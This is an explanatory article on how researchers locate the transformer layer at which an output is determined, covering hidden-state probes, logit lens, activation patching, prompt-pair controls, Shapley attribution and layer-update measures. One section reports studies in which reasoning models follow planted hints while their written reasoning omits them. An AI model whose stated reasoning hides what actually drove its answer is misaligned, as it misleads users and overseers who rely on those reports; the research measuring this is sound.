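# Finding the layer at which a transformer's output is determined: tracking hidden states compared with testing inputs and outputs

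## What it means for an output to be determined at a layer

A transformer is a neural network that takes a piece of text and predicts what comes next. Most language models, including ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. Each layer in a transformer (GPT-3 has 96) revises a set of vectors from the layer below, and the vectors from the top layer give the prediction. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights can record the vectors after every layer. Researchers do this to find the layer at which a piece of information, such as an opinion the user has voiced, starts to shape the answer.

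The alternative is to change only the prompt and see whether the answer changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, rates such input–output testing as fast and practical for broad coverage, but not as a way to reveal internal computation. It can show that the opinion changed the answer, but not at which layer. Recording the vectors could identify such a layer, but which one it identifies depends on what "the layer where the output is determined" means. The phrase has at least four reasonable meanings, and they can pick out different layers in the same model.

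### From the prompt to the next token

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. A vector here is a list of numbers, with hundreds in small models and thousands or more in large ones. Each layer replaces the vector at each position with a revised vector of the same length. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state. The embedding is written h(0), and the state after l layers is written h(l).

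A layer has two parts. The first is attention, which consists of many "heads" that work in parallel. At each position, a head compares the state there with the states at that position and all earlier ones, and the comparison gives each of them a weight. The weights add up to 1. The head's output at position i is then a weighted sum,

output(i) = Σ w(i,j) · h(j) · W, over all positions j up to i,

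where w(i,j) is the weight that position i gives to position j and W is a matrix that the model learned in training. The second part is the feed-forward block, also known as the MLP. It takes the state at a single position, multiplies it by a matrix that makes it much longer, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that brings it back to the original length.

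Neither part overwrites the state. Both add to it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention + feed-forward

The feed-forward block works on the sum after attention has added to it. By these equations, the state after any layer equals the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this sum the residual stream. They noted that information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, for example by adding its negative. This matters when attributing an output to a layer, because the state after layer 20 comes mostly from layers 1 to 19, and whatever shows up in it may have been added many layers earlier.

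The model multiplies the last state by the unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, giving a token with score s the probability e^s / Σe^s, where the sum is over all tokens in the vocabulary. Because matrix multiplication distributes over a sum, each score also splits into separate contributions, one from the embedding and one from each head and each feed-forward block. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) give the full decomposition in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

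Normalisation is a remaining complication. The model rescales a copy of the state before each block and again before the unembedding. Current models usually use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) gives equations for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models in which each block works on the rescaled copy and adds its output to the stream, which is not itself rescaled. Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations, as do Barez and colleagues. They argue that for any one input it amounts to a fixed linear operation, which the neighbouring matrices can absorb, and a single scaling factor. But that factor depends on the whole state, so a large entry to which the unembedding gives no weight can still shrink all the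 scores.

Some recent models depart from the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, describes several residual streams side by side. If X stacks those streams into one matrix and F is the layer, the update is

X(l+1) = B·X(l) + C·F(A·X(l)),

where A combines the streams into a single input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output among the streams, and B mixes the streams with one another. Another design, which *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) credits to the team behind the Kimi models, gives up the equal sum. Each layer instead works on a weighted mixture of earlier outputs, and, as *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains, the model learns which of them to draw on. Most interpretability methods tacitly assume a single stream, according to Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate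 and Rescue*. They trained a 781-million-parameter model with four streams and copied the state of one stream at a time from one prompt's run into another's. One of the four kept a strong effect on the output deep into the middle layers. The effect of the others was weak or faded with depth. For a model like this, "the state after layer 12" is four vectors, and a claim about a layer needs to name the stream as well.

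### The final position

The model predicts the next token at every position in the prompt, but only the prediction at the last position concerns text that does not exist yet. The answer therefore depends on the last-layer state at that position. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) says of this state that "it alone drives next-token prediction", and states at earlier positions matter only insofar as they shape it. For a longer answer, the model appends each generated token and runs again, with a new final position each time.

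In the prompt "The capital of France is", the final position holds the token "is", whose embedding contains nothing about France or capitals. The feed-forward block, normalisation and the unembedding work on each position separately, so only attention combines states from different positions. If the model answers "Paris", some attention head at some layer must have carried information about France to the last position, either directly or through a token in between. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding. It can only learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often comes after "Barack".

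Attention in a standard language model also runs in only one direction, so the state at a position depends only on the tokens up to and including that position, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains. If two prompts first differ at their tenth token, their states at positions one to nine are the same at every layer, and a difference there suggests a bug in the experiment (or rounding, discussed below). Locating information therefore requires a position as well as a layer. Information about France may stay at the position of "France" through ten layers before any attention head moves it to the final position, and a researcher who looks only at the final position would first find it at layer 11.

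Some newer models also use "linear attention" to carry information between token positions. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes layers of this kind, which keep a summary of the earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory and update it token by token. Kimi's version combines three such layers with one layer of ordinary attention over the whole text. Information still moves between positions through the attention part of each layer, but the linear-attention layers have no separate weights on individual earlier tokens for a researcher to inspect.

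### Why the question needs two runs

The weights do not change while a model answers, so the prompt and weights together determine the distribution over next tokens. The choice of token is random only if the software then samples from that distribution instead of taking the most probable token.

Users of commercial services see answers vary even when they have switched off the random draw. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that the operations in a model's forward pass are nevertheless deterministic. The variation comes mainly from batching, as *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) explains. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions slightly affects the result, and the software changes that order with the size of the batch in which it processes a request. The effect on hidden states seems minor, since the same paper found that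 batch size left the states over the prompt largely unchanged. It is still sensible to run both halves of a comparison under the same conditions.

Strictly speaking, the input tokens determine the output before layer 1. The states at all positions after layer 10, together with the weights of the remaining layers, also determine it, as completely as the states after layer 30 do. For a single run, the question "at which layer is the output determined?" therefore has either no answer or the uninformative answer "at every layer".

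A prompt pair helps define what it means for an output to be determined at a layer. The two prompts differ only in the information under study, and the model answers them differently. We can then ask how, and at which layer, the difference between the prompts becomes a difference between the answers. A convenient measure of the difference between the answers is the logit difference, the score of one candidate answer minus the score of the other.

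Asking at which layer an output is determined requires specifying a contrasting prompt. Comparing "The capital of France is" with "The capital of Italy is" tests how the model uses the country, while comparing it with "The currency of France is" tests how the model uses the relation. There is no reason to expect both comparisons to give the same layer, even though the first prompt and its answer are the same in each.

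### Four senses of "determined"

In the weakest sense, an output is determined at a layer when the relevant information is present in the hidden state there. The standard test is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states from many prompts to recover some property, such as whether the user has voiced an opinion. If the probe does clearly better than chance on new prompts, the property is present at that layer. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, in a standard transformer, two different prompts almost surely end in different last-layer states at the final position, and they found no two that coincided in billions of comparisons on six models. In principle, then, the final state identifies the entire prompt, and a decoder of unlimited power could recover any property of it. Finding that a property is present is therefore informative only if the decoder has modest power,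 which is why the probe must be small.

An answer is *readable* at a layer if the model's own output machinery would already produce it from the state there. The usual test is the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to an earlier state. Being readable is a stronger condition than being present. If the lens shows different answers for the two prompts of a pair, something in the state must distinguish them, but a state can also distinguish the prompts when the lens shows the same answer for both. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example in which a state holds a label Z that is either 0 or 1, and the two candidate answers score 0 and Z − 2. The label can be recovered exactly from the second score, which is −2 or −1, but that score is always below 0, so the model gives the first answer whatever the label is.

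An answer can also be readable at layer 12, give way to another at layer 15 and return at layer 20. Hence the third sense, *settled*: the lens answer no longer changes. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), a study of transformers that make predictions from tables of data, defines the settling point as

s = min{ l : ŷ(k) = ŷ(last) for all k ≥ l },

where ŷ(k) is the prediction one would read off after layer k. In words, s is the earliest layer from which every prediction agrees with the final one. Nobody can tell from the state at layer s alone that the answer has settled there, since the definition refers to all the layers above.

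Measured this way, language models tend to settle late, though they vary a lot. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) followed the top-ranked token through six models. In five of them, more than half of tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. The share was 33% in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 85% in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. *The Hard Decision Layer* (Kejriwal, 2026) instead tracked the average rank of the four answer options across many multiple-choice questions, and found that the ranks stabilised after layer 25 of a Qwen model. That figure describes the model on the test as a whole, and its answer to a single question may settle well before or after that layer.

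In the models that *When Does Depth Help?* examined, confidence and the internal representation could keep changing in later layers after the predicted class had settled.

The first three senses come from observation, but the fourth, *causally effective*, needs an intervention. A state is causally effective if replacing it changes the output. Researchers test this by activation patching, which copies a state from one run into another and measures the change in the answer. Of the four senses, only this one shows directly that the rest of the computation depends on the state. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between information that one can decode from a network and information that the network uses. It traces the distinction to neuroscience, where experimenters could decode what category of object a person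 was looking at from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how the person would categorise it.

How well a probe can decode information from a hidden state doesn't reliably show whether that state affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, replacing the states at the positions that showed the objects flipped the prediction, although probes found little information about the count there. In the last layer, probes recovered the count accurately from those positions, but replacing the states no longer affected the prediction. In language models, *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) looked for the attention heads that represent how far into the future a text's concerns extend. The heads that encoded this best were almost entirely different from the heads that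 causally used it.

Hu and colleagues stress that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. For example, replacing a state that carries the user's opinion may flip the output, and so may replacing one that carries the finished answer.

### A toy model with four layers

In a real model, nobody knows beforehand which layer does what, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found the right layer. A model small enough to work out by hand avoids this problem. Suppose two prompts ask the same question, which has two possible answers, one right and one wrong. The plain prompt contains only the question. The opinion prompt first states that the user believes the wrong answer, then asks the question. Both prompts end in the same token.

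The state at the final position has three numbers, (a, b, n). The output depends on the first alone: the right answer scores a and the wrong answer scores −a. The number b records whether the user has voiced the wrong opinion. The number n stands for everything else that a hidden state contains and that has no bearing on this question. There is no normalisation. The state starts at (0, 0, 1) in both runs, and each of the four layers adds something to it:

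- Layer 1 adds 4 to n.
- Layer 2 adds 1 to b if the prompt states the wrong opinion, and otherwise adds nothing. This is the attention step, since the opinion stands earlier in the prompt.
- Layer 3 adds 2 − 4b to a.
- Layer 4 doubles a, or in other words adds a to itself.

In the plain run, b stays at 0, so layer 3 adds 2 and layer 4 turns 2 into 4. In the opinion run, b is 1, so layer 3 adds 2 − 4 = −2 and layer 4 turns −2 into −4.

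| State after | Plain run | Opinion run |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Layer 1 | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 5) |
| Layer 2 | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 1, 5) |
| Layer 3 | (2, 0, 5) | (−2, 1, 5) |
| Layer 4 | (4, 0, 5) | (−4, 1, 5) |

The plain run ends with a score of 4 for the right answer and −4 for the wrong one, a logit difference of 8. Softmax turns this into a probability of about 99.97% for the right answer. In the opinion run the scores are reversed, so the wrong answer has a probability of about 99.97%.

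The example leaves out normalisation to keep the arithmetic simple. The root mean square of (4, 0, 5) is about 3.7, so RMSNorm (with all its learned weights at 1) would reduce the score of 4 to about 1.1. The model would still give the right answer but with much less confidence, mostly because of n, which the unembedding ignores.

Layers 2, 3 and 4 could each be said to have determined the wrong answer. Layer 2 brought the opinion to the final position, and the two runs are identical up to that point. But after layer 2 the value of a is still 0 in both runs, so neither answer is ahead. Layer 3 turned the opinion into a preference for the wrong answer, but it left a at −2. The model's actual output depends on the −4 that layer 4 produced by applying the same rule in both runs, without involving b.

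## Testing through inputs and outputs first

Before looking for the layer at which a user's opinion affects a model's answer, an investigator should check that the opinion changes the answer at all. This check requires only prompts and replies, so it works even on models whose weights are secret. It also produces the prompt pairs needed for later measurements of hidden states.

### Prompt pairs and their controls

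Ideally, the two prompts in a pair differ in a single fact. In practice, changing a fact also changes the wording, and wording affects a model's answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased a sentence instead, the model changed its answer on 14.1%. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the experiment gives no reason to think the model is especially sensitive to gender.

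The first control to add is therefore a paraphrase that changes about as many tokens as the edit under study, since larger rewordings change more answers. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers when the paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% when it altered 60%. The second control is an irrelevant edit, such as the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment", which Yang and colleagues put in front of each case.

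In the opinion example, one prompt has an extra sentence, so the control prompt should have one too. It also helps to include a version that mentions the wrong answer without endorsing it, because the words alone may change the model's answer. If the prompts will later be used to compare hidden states, they should also have the same number of tokens and end in the same token, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

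These controls can overturn published results. An earlier study had reported that language models' medical advice depends on the patient's gender and writing style. Yang and colleagues repeated it on two Llama models with matched paraphrases, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all for the smaller model and more colourful language. Repeating the same prompt to measure chance variation was not enough of a control. Of 24 effects, 14 exceeded that variation, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase. The method can still detect a real effect. When the question was simply whether the patient was male, swapping the gender flipped 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. However, with only 100 cases, the medical tests could have missed small effects, and a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning makes real effects harder to detect.

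### Choosing a measure and estimating the error

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of prompt pairs on which the answer changes. It misses shifts that don't change the answer, such as a fall in its probability from 95% to 85%. The logit difference measures both the size and direction of these shifts. Yang and colleagues showed the model Qwen3-32B short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Making the biography female lowered the score of "professor" relative to "nurse" by about 0.5. This rarely changed the answer, because the scores had a standard deviation of 15 to 20. The flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than for paraphrases, so someone who looked only at flips might have called the model unbiased.

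Closed models often do not come with logits, but the investigator can send each prompt many times and count the answers. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used such counts in *Would this change your answer?* to explain a mistake by Google's Gemma 3 27B. A piece of code contained a function that returns a random number and has parameters named "max" and "min". Given the values 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 replies. After the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma got it wrong in 1 of 30.

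If the answer of interest has frequency p under one prompt and q under the other, with n replies to each, the standard error of the difference is approximately

√( p(1−p)/n + q(1−q)/n ).

For Gemma this is 0.07, which puts the drop at 83 percentage points, give or take 14. Thirty replies are plenty to detect an effect of that size, but far too few to detect a shift from 50% to 60%, where the margin is 25 points either way. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 750 replies to each prompt.

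Counting does not work for free-form answers, which are rarely worded the same way twice. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, instead score how similar the replies are in meaning. They compare the similarities among replies to the original prompt with the similarities between those replies and replies to the edited prompt. Then they repeatedly shuffle all the replies into two random groups and recompute the difference each time. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one. On a medical question, telling GPT-4 to act as a doctor gave a difference of 0.22, which would have been easy to mistake for an effect but was within the range of chance. Telling it to act as a comedian gave a difference of 0.32, which was outside that range.

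A claim about a kind of prompt needs many pairs, because a thousand replies to one question are evidence only about that question. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) account for this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* by resampling whole questions, along with all their replies, when they compute confidence intervals. Looking at the effect on each question separately also helps, because an average shift of 10 points could mean that every answer moved slightly or that a tenth of them reversed completely. The reversed answers are much better material for a study of hidden states.

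### Deleting parts of the prompt

A long prompt may contain dozens of passages that could affect the output. The usual way to test them, called leave-one-out, is to delete each passage in turn and measure how much the output changes. Deletion also shortens the prompt and can leave a sentence referring to something that is no longer there, so replacing the passage with a neutral one of the same length often isolates its effect better.

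Leave-one-out fails when passages provide overlapping information. Suppose a prompt asks which country a parcel came from and contains two clues, a French stamp and a return address in Lyon. The model answers "France" 90% of the time with either clue or both, and 10% of the time with neither. Deleting one clue changes nothing, because the other remains. Leave-one-out would therefore suggest that neither clue matters, although deleting both lowers the rate of "France" answers by 80 percentage points. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) describes the same problem with near-duplicate documents, and *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it for teams of AI agents in which some members duplicate others.

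The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by testing every combination. For n passages it is

φ(x) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with x) − v(S) ],

where S runs over all sets of passages that leave out x, |S| is the number of passages in the set, and v is the output being measured. This is the average change that x makes when one adds the passages in a random order. With two clues there are two orders. If the stamp comes first, it raises the frequency of "France" from 10% to 90%, a change of 80 points. If it comes second, it adds nothing. Its Shapley value is the average, 40. The address also gets 40, and together they account for the full 80.

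But the value of 40 could have arisen differently. Another model might answer "France" only when the prompt contains both clues. A third might answer "France" when given one clue but not when given both, because the two together resemble a trick question.

| | Either clue is enough | Both are needed | Together they cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "France" with neither clue | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| With one clue | 90% | 10% | 90% |
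| With both clues | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Leave-one-out score of each clue | 0 | 80 | −80 |
| Shapley value of each clue | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The first two models have the same Shapley values, although deleting the stamp has no effect on one and a large effect on the other. In the third model, each clue has a Shapley value of 0, yet deleting either one changes the answer by 80 points. The first three rows contain all the information, so it is better to report them with the scores whenever there are few enough rows to print.

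The number of combinations doubles with each added passage, so ten passages have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) describes a shortcut that tests combinations only within a window of neighbouring passages, but it can give different credit to two passages that contribute equally. The paper also shows that when the model's replies are randomly sampled, the passages' credit values can fail to add up to the total effect. Each combination's result is added in some parts of the calculation and subtracted in others, and these terms no longer cancel if the model generates a new random reply each time. Reusing one stored result per combination restores the sum but doesn't make that result more accurate, so each combination still needs enough replies for a reliable estimate.

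### What attribution scores cannot tell

The Shapley value is one of many feature attribution methods, which give each part of an input a score for its contribution to the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of these methods can fail at the basic task of predicting how a small change to the input would affect the output. The family includes SHAP, a popular method built on Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference input.

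The theorem applies to methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline inputs. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is just a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. Now suppose that someone sees only the scores and has to decide between two hypotheses, for example that raising a feature increases the output or that it decreases it. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the second when it is true, and specificity is the probability of sticking with the first when that one is true, both taken for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

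specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin flip already achieves equality, so nobody can guarantee doing better than a coin flip from the scores alone.

A case with one feature shows why. If the current input is 1 and the baseline is 0, completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0), whatever values f takes in between. The score is therefore 1 if f rises steadily from 0 to 1, and also if f climbs to 2 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1, although in the second case raising the feature above its current value lowers the output. Similarly, the general proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes the function elsewhere to give the score any desired value.

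The proof assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain such bent functions, which neural networks of moderate size can represent. Real trained networks might still be better behaved, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler methods that use only points near the input sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

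The theorem concerns features that vary continuously, and its authors expect it to extend to discrete features with more than a few values. A clue that is either in the prompt or not has only two values, so neither the theorem nor the expected extension covers it. The parcel example still has the same problem, since we can't tell from either a 40 or a 0 what deleting the stamp would do.

The remedy is to run the model on the inputs in question. Bilodeau and colleagues give a guarantee for this too. Suppose the output changes by at most L per unit of the feature, and one wants to know if it moves by ε or more anywhere within a distance δ. A test with n random trials never raises a false alarm, and it catches a real effect with probability

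1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials give 92%. When ten features are varied together, reaching 90% takes roughly 20,000 trials. A narrow question needs far fewer trials than a vague one, which is a good reason to choose the prompt pair before testing.

### Comparing the changed answer with the stated reasons

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that text reliably named the inputs that affected the answer, one could read it instead of deleting inputs to test their effect. Several experiments have tested whether it does by adding a hint to the prompt.

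Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a randomly chosen wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another to the model itself in an earlier conversation. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. A second model judged that the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases overall, but in only 53.9% of those with the professor hint and 35.5% of those with the earlier-conversation hint.

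The experiment follows the design of Chen and colleagues (2025), whose paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* reported much lower acknowledgment rates. According to Young, these were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and suggests that more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and possible updates to the model explain the gap. The choice of judge matters, because a different procedure applied to Young's own cases gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. The percentages are therefore evidence that models often omit an influential hint, but not a fixed property of any model.

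Young also ran each prompt only once, so the changed wording, rather than the hint's content, may have caused some of the switches. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, control for chance more strictly. They count a user's suggestion as influential only if the model gives the suggested answer when the suggestion is present and at most once in four tries when it is absent. They asked eleven frontier models to end each answer by naming the information it relied on. Nine of them named an influential suggestion in only 1–31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also credited the suggestion in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference.

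Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. When they sampled 16 chains of reasoning for the same question, the chance that Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once rose to nearly 90%, but it stayed below 50% for two Llama models. Extra samples hardly helped with hints hidden in formatting or metadata. The objection is fair as a point about the model's honesty, but a user normally sees only one chain of reasoning, and if it omits the hint, it doesn't help the user find out what changed the answer.

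Planted hints are artificial, so the next test, by Sarfati and colleagues, removed real evidence instead. Their model forecasts world events from news articles in the prompt. They deleted 1,303 articles, one at a time, and compared the new forecasts with those from fresh runs of the full prompt. In 460 cases, the stated probability moved by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of these (23%), the wording of the reasoning changed no more than it did between runs of the same prompt. When they inserted a fake article, the model usually treated it as real and openly cited it. It used the article without mentioning it on only 12 of 489 questions.

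The 23% is approximate. Each forecast was an average of three replies, so some of the 5-point shifts could be noise. A score based on shared words and characters may also miss a small but important change in the argument. Some of the other 843 articles may also have been relevant. If two of them reported the same event, deleting only one would have had as little effect as deleting the French stamp.

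### Why these tests cannot name a layer

With good controls, input–output tests can establish that a piece of information matters, how much, and for which prompts. Zhou and colleagues say their measure captures "dependence, not internal reliance". The measure counts a suggestion as having no influence if it only reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway, regardless of how the model uses it internally. Even when a suggestion does change the answer, testing more prompts would not show where in the network the change happened.

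The four-layer toy model, in which layer 2 records the opinion in b and layer 3 acts on it, makes this easy to see. Consider a twin in which layer 2 writes nothing. Its layer 3 has an attention head that looks back at the prompt and reads the opinion directly. Let o be 1 if the prompt states the wrong opinion and 0 otherwise. Layer 3 of the twin adds 2 − 4o to a, and layer 4 doubles a as before. With the opinion in the prompt, the states at the final position are:

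| State after | Original | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 5) |
| Layer 2 | (0, 1, 5) | (0, 0, 5) |
| Layer 3 | (−2, 1, 5) | (−2, 0, 5) |
| Layer 4 | (−4, 1, 5) | (−4, 0, 5) |

Without the opinion, o and b are both 0 and the two models have identical states throughout. The output depends only on a, which ends at 4 − 8o in both models for every prompt. The models therefore have the same flip rates, logit differences and Shapley values, which are all calculated from outputs alone. But the opinion reaches the final position at layer 2 in one model and at layer 3 in the other.

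The layer that determines the answer can also differ. A third model could leave *a* at 0 through layer 3, then have layer 4 read the prompt and add 4 − 8*o* in a single step. Its outputs would be the same, but no answer would be ahead until the last layer. Telling the three models apart requires recording their hidden states. After layer 2, the original has a 1 where the other two have a 0, and after layer 3, the twin has a −2 where the third model still has a 0.

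## Measuring how far the state moves at each layer

The simplest measurement to compute from recorded hidden states is how much each layer changed the state it received. This needs only one prompt and no further training, and it gives one number per layer. The layer with the largest number did not determine the output in the toy model, and experiments on real models give little reason to assume that it does in those models.

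### Measures for a single layer

Let h be the state at some position before a layer, and let u be the layer's update, the total that its attention and feed-forward parts add. The state after the layer is h + u. The most direct measure of change is the update's length, or norm, written ‖u‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The relative update, ‖u‖ / ‖h‖, divides this by the length of the state, because the same update changes a short state proportionally more than a long one.

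Other measures ignore length and compare directions, using the cosine similarity

cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Researchers use it in two ways that are easy to confuse. The cosine between the state before a layer, h, and the state after it, h + u, measures how far the layer turned the state. Papers usually report this as 1 − cos, so that 0 means no turn, or as the angular distance, arccos(cos) / π, which runs from 0 to 1. The cosine between h and the update u is positive if the update reinforces the state, negative if it works against the state and zero if the two are at right angles.

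For the toy model's run with the opinion in the prompt, the measures are:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update u | (0, 0, 4) | (0, 1, 0) | (−2, 0, 0) | (−2, 0, 0) |
| Norm of u | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Relative update | 4 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 1 − cos(h, h + u) | 0 | 0.019 | 0.069 | 0.042 |
| Angular distance | 0 | 0.063 | 0.119 | 0.093 |
| cos(h, u) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |

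The norm and the relative update are largest at layer 1, which only enlarged n and could be removed without changing the output. The state turned furthest at layer 3, where the opinion became a preference for the wrong answer. No measure is largest at layer 2, where the opinion entered. Layer 2 has the smallest norm, although without it b would stay at 0 and the model would give the right answer.

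The last row comes closest, since a cosine of 0 at layers 2 and 3 suggests that both wrote something new. But a layer that wrote a new, irrelevant number would also have a cosine of 0.

The two uses of the cosine are related. If r is the relative update and c is cos(h, u), then

cos(h, h + u) = (1 + rc) / √(1 + 2rc + r²).

If an update is at right angles to the state and a tenth as long, the cosine between the states before and after it is 0.995. This is why neighbouring states in real models look almost identical. Csordás and colleagues found cosines close to 1 between many neighbouring layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and learned much more by comparing the updates with the state.

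### The midpoint of Llama 3.1 70B

On ten problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions, the relative update was fairly steady through the first half of the network and then dropped sharply, especially for attention. It rose again only in the last few layers. The cosine between update and state started near zero, was mostly positive for a while, and was then mostly negative for the rest of the first half. It became positive again at about the depth where the relative update dropped.

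Csordás and colleagues interpret a negative cosine as erasing information and a positive one as strengthening what is already there. On this reading, much of the first half of the model's layers erases and rewrites the state, and the second half strengthens it. They caution that models may store many features in overlapping directions, so a direction doesn't correspond neatly to one piece of information. They also caution that a layer can erase one thing and write another in the same update, and the cosine would then show only the erasing.

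The drop in the relative update is also hard to interpret, because the architecture is expected to cause some decline. Suppose that every update has norm 1 and is at right angles to all the others. By Pythagoras, the state after l updates has norm √l, so the relative update falls from 1/√4 = 0.5 at layer 5 to 1/√64 = 0.125 at layer 65, even though both layers add the same amount. Training could offset this by giving later layers larger weights, but most training includes weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

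Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, measured states at the final position for 10,000 Wikipedia texts and found that the average norm increased over the hidden layers of all three language models they tested. Plotting the norm of the update and the relative update alongside the 1/√l curve helps check whether this growth accounts for a fall in the relative update. The curve falls smoothly, so it would not by itself explain a sharp drop halfway through Llama's layers.

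The later layers make smaller updates, but when Csordás and colleagues skipped layers one at a time, those in the second half were about as important to the prediction as those in the first. The pattern varies between models. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seemed to matter less than the late ones.

### Small changes that later layers amplify

Several methods for shrinking models rank layers by 1 − cos(h, h + u), averaged over many tokens, and treat the layers with the lowest scores as dispensable. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that the lowest-scoring layer can be essential. For any set of distinct prompts with assigned answers, and any small number ε, there is a transformer that answers every prompt correctly but gets them all wrong if its lowest-scoring layer, which scores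 ε, is removed.

The core of their proof is a construction that works with three numbers and three layers. The first number is the score of the right answer, the second is the score of the wrong answer, and the third has no effect on the output. With one choice of values, the state develops as follows:

| State after | Full model | Without layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
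| Layer 1: add 100 to the third number | (0, 1, 100) | (0, 1, 100) |
| Layer 2: add 1 to the first number | (1, 1, 100) | – |
| Layer 3: multiply the first number by 101, subtract 100 from the third | (101, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |

The full model gives the right answer by a wide margin, and removing layer 2 makes the answer wrong. Yet layer 2 scores only 0.00005, while layers 1 and 3 both score 0.99. Replacing 100 with a larger number can make layer 2's score arbitrarily small. This happens because a later layer amplifies layer 2's small change, while other layers make large changes to a number that the output ignores. The toy opinion model has both features in a milder form, since layer 4 doubles a and layer 1 inflates n.

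Hinostroza and colleagues also tested three trained models, Mistral, Pythia and OLMo, because a theorem about what is possible doesn't show that trained models behave this way. They removed each of 28 middle layers in turn and measured accuracy on ten datasets. The correlation between a layer's score and the resulting change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. Removing a layer with a higher score therefore tended to reduce accuracy more, as the method assumes, but the score accounts for only about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation in those changes (the squared correlations).

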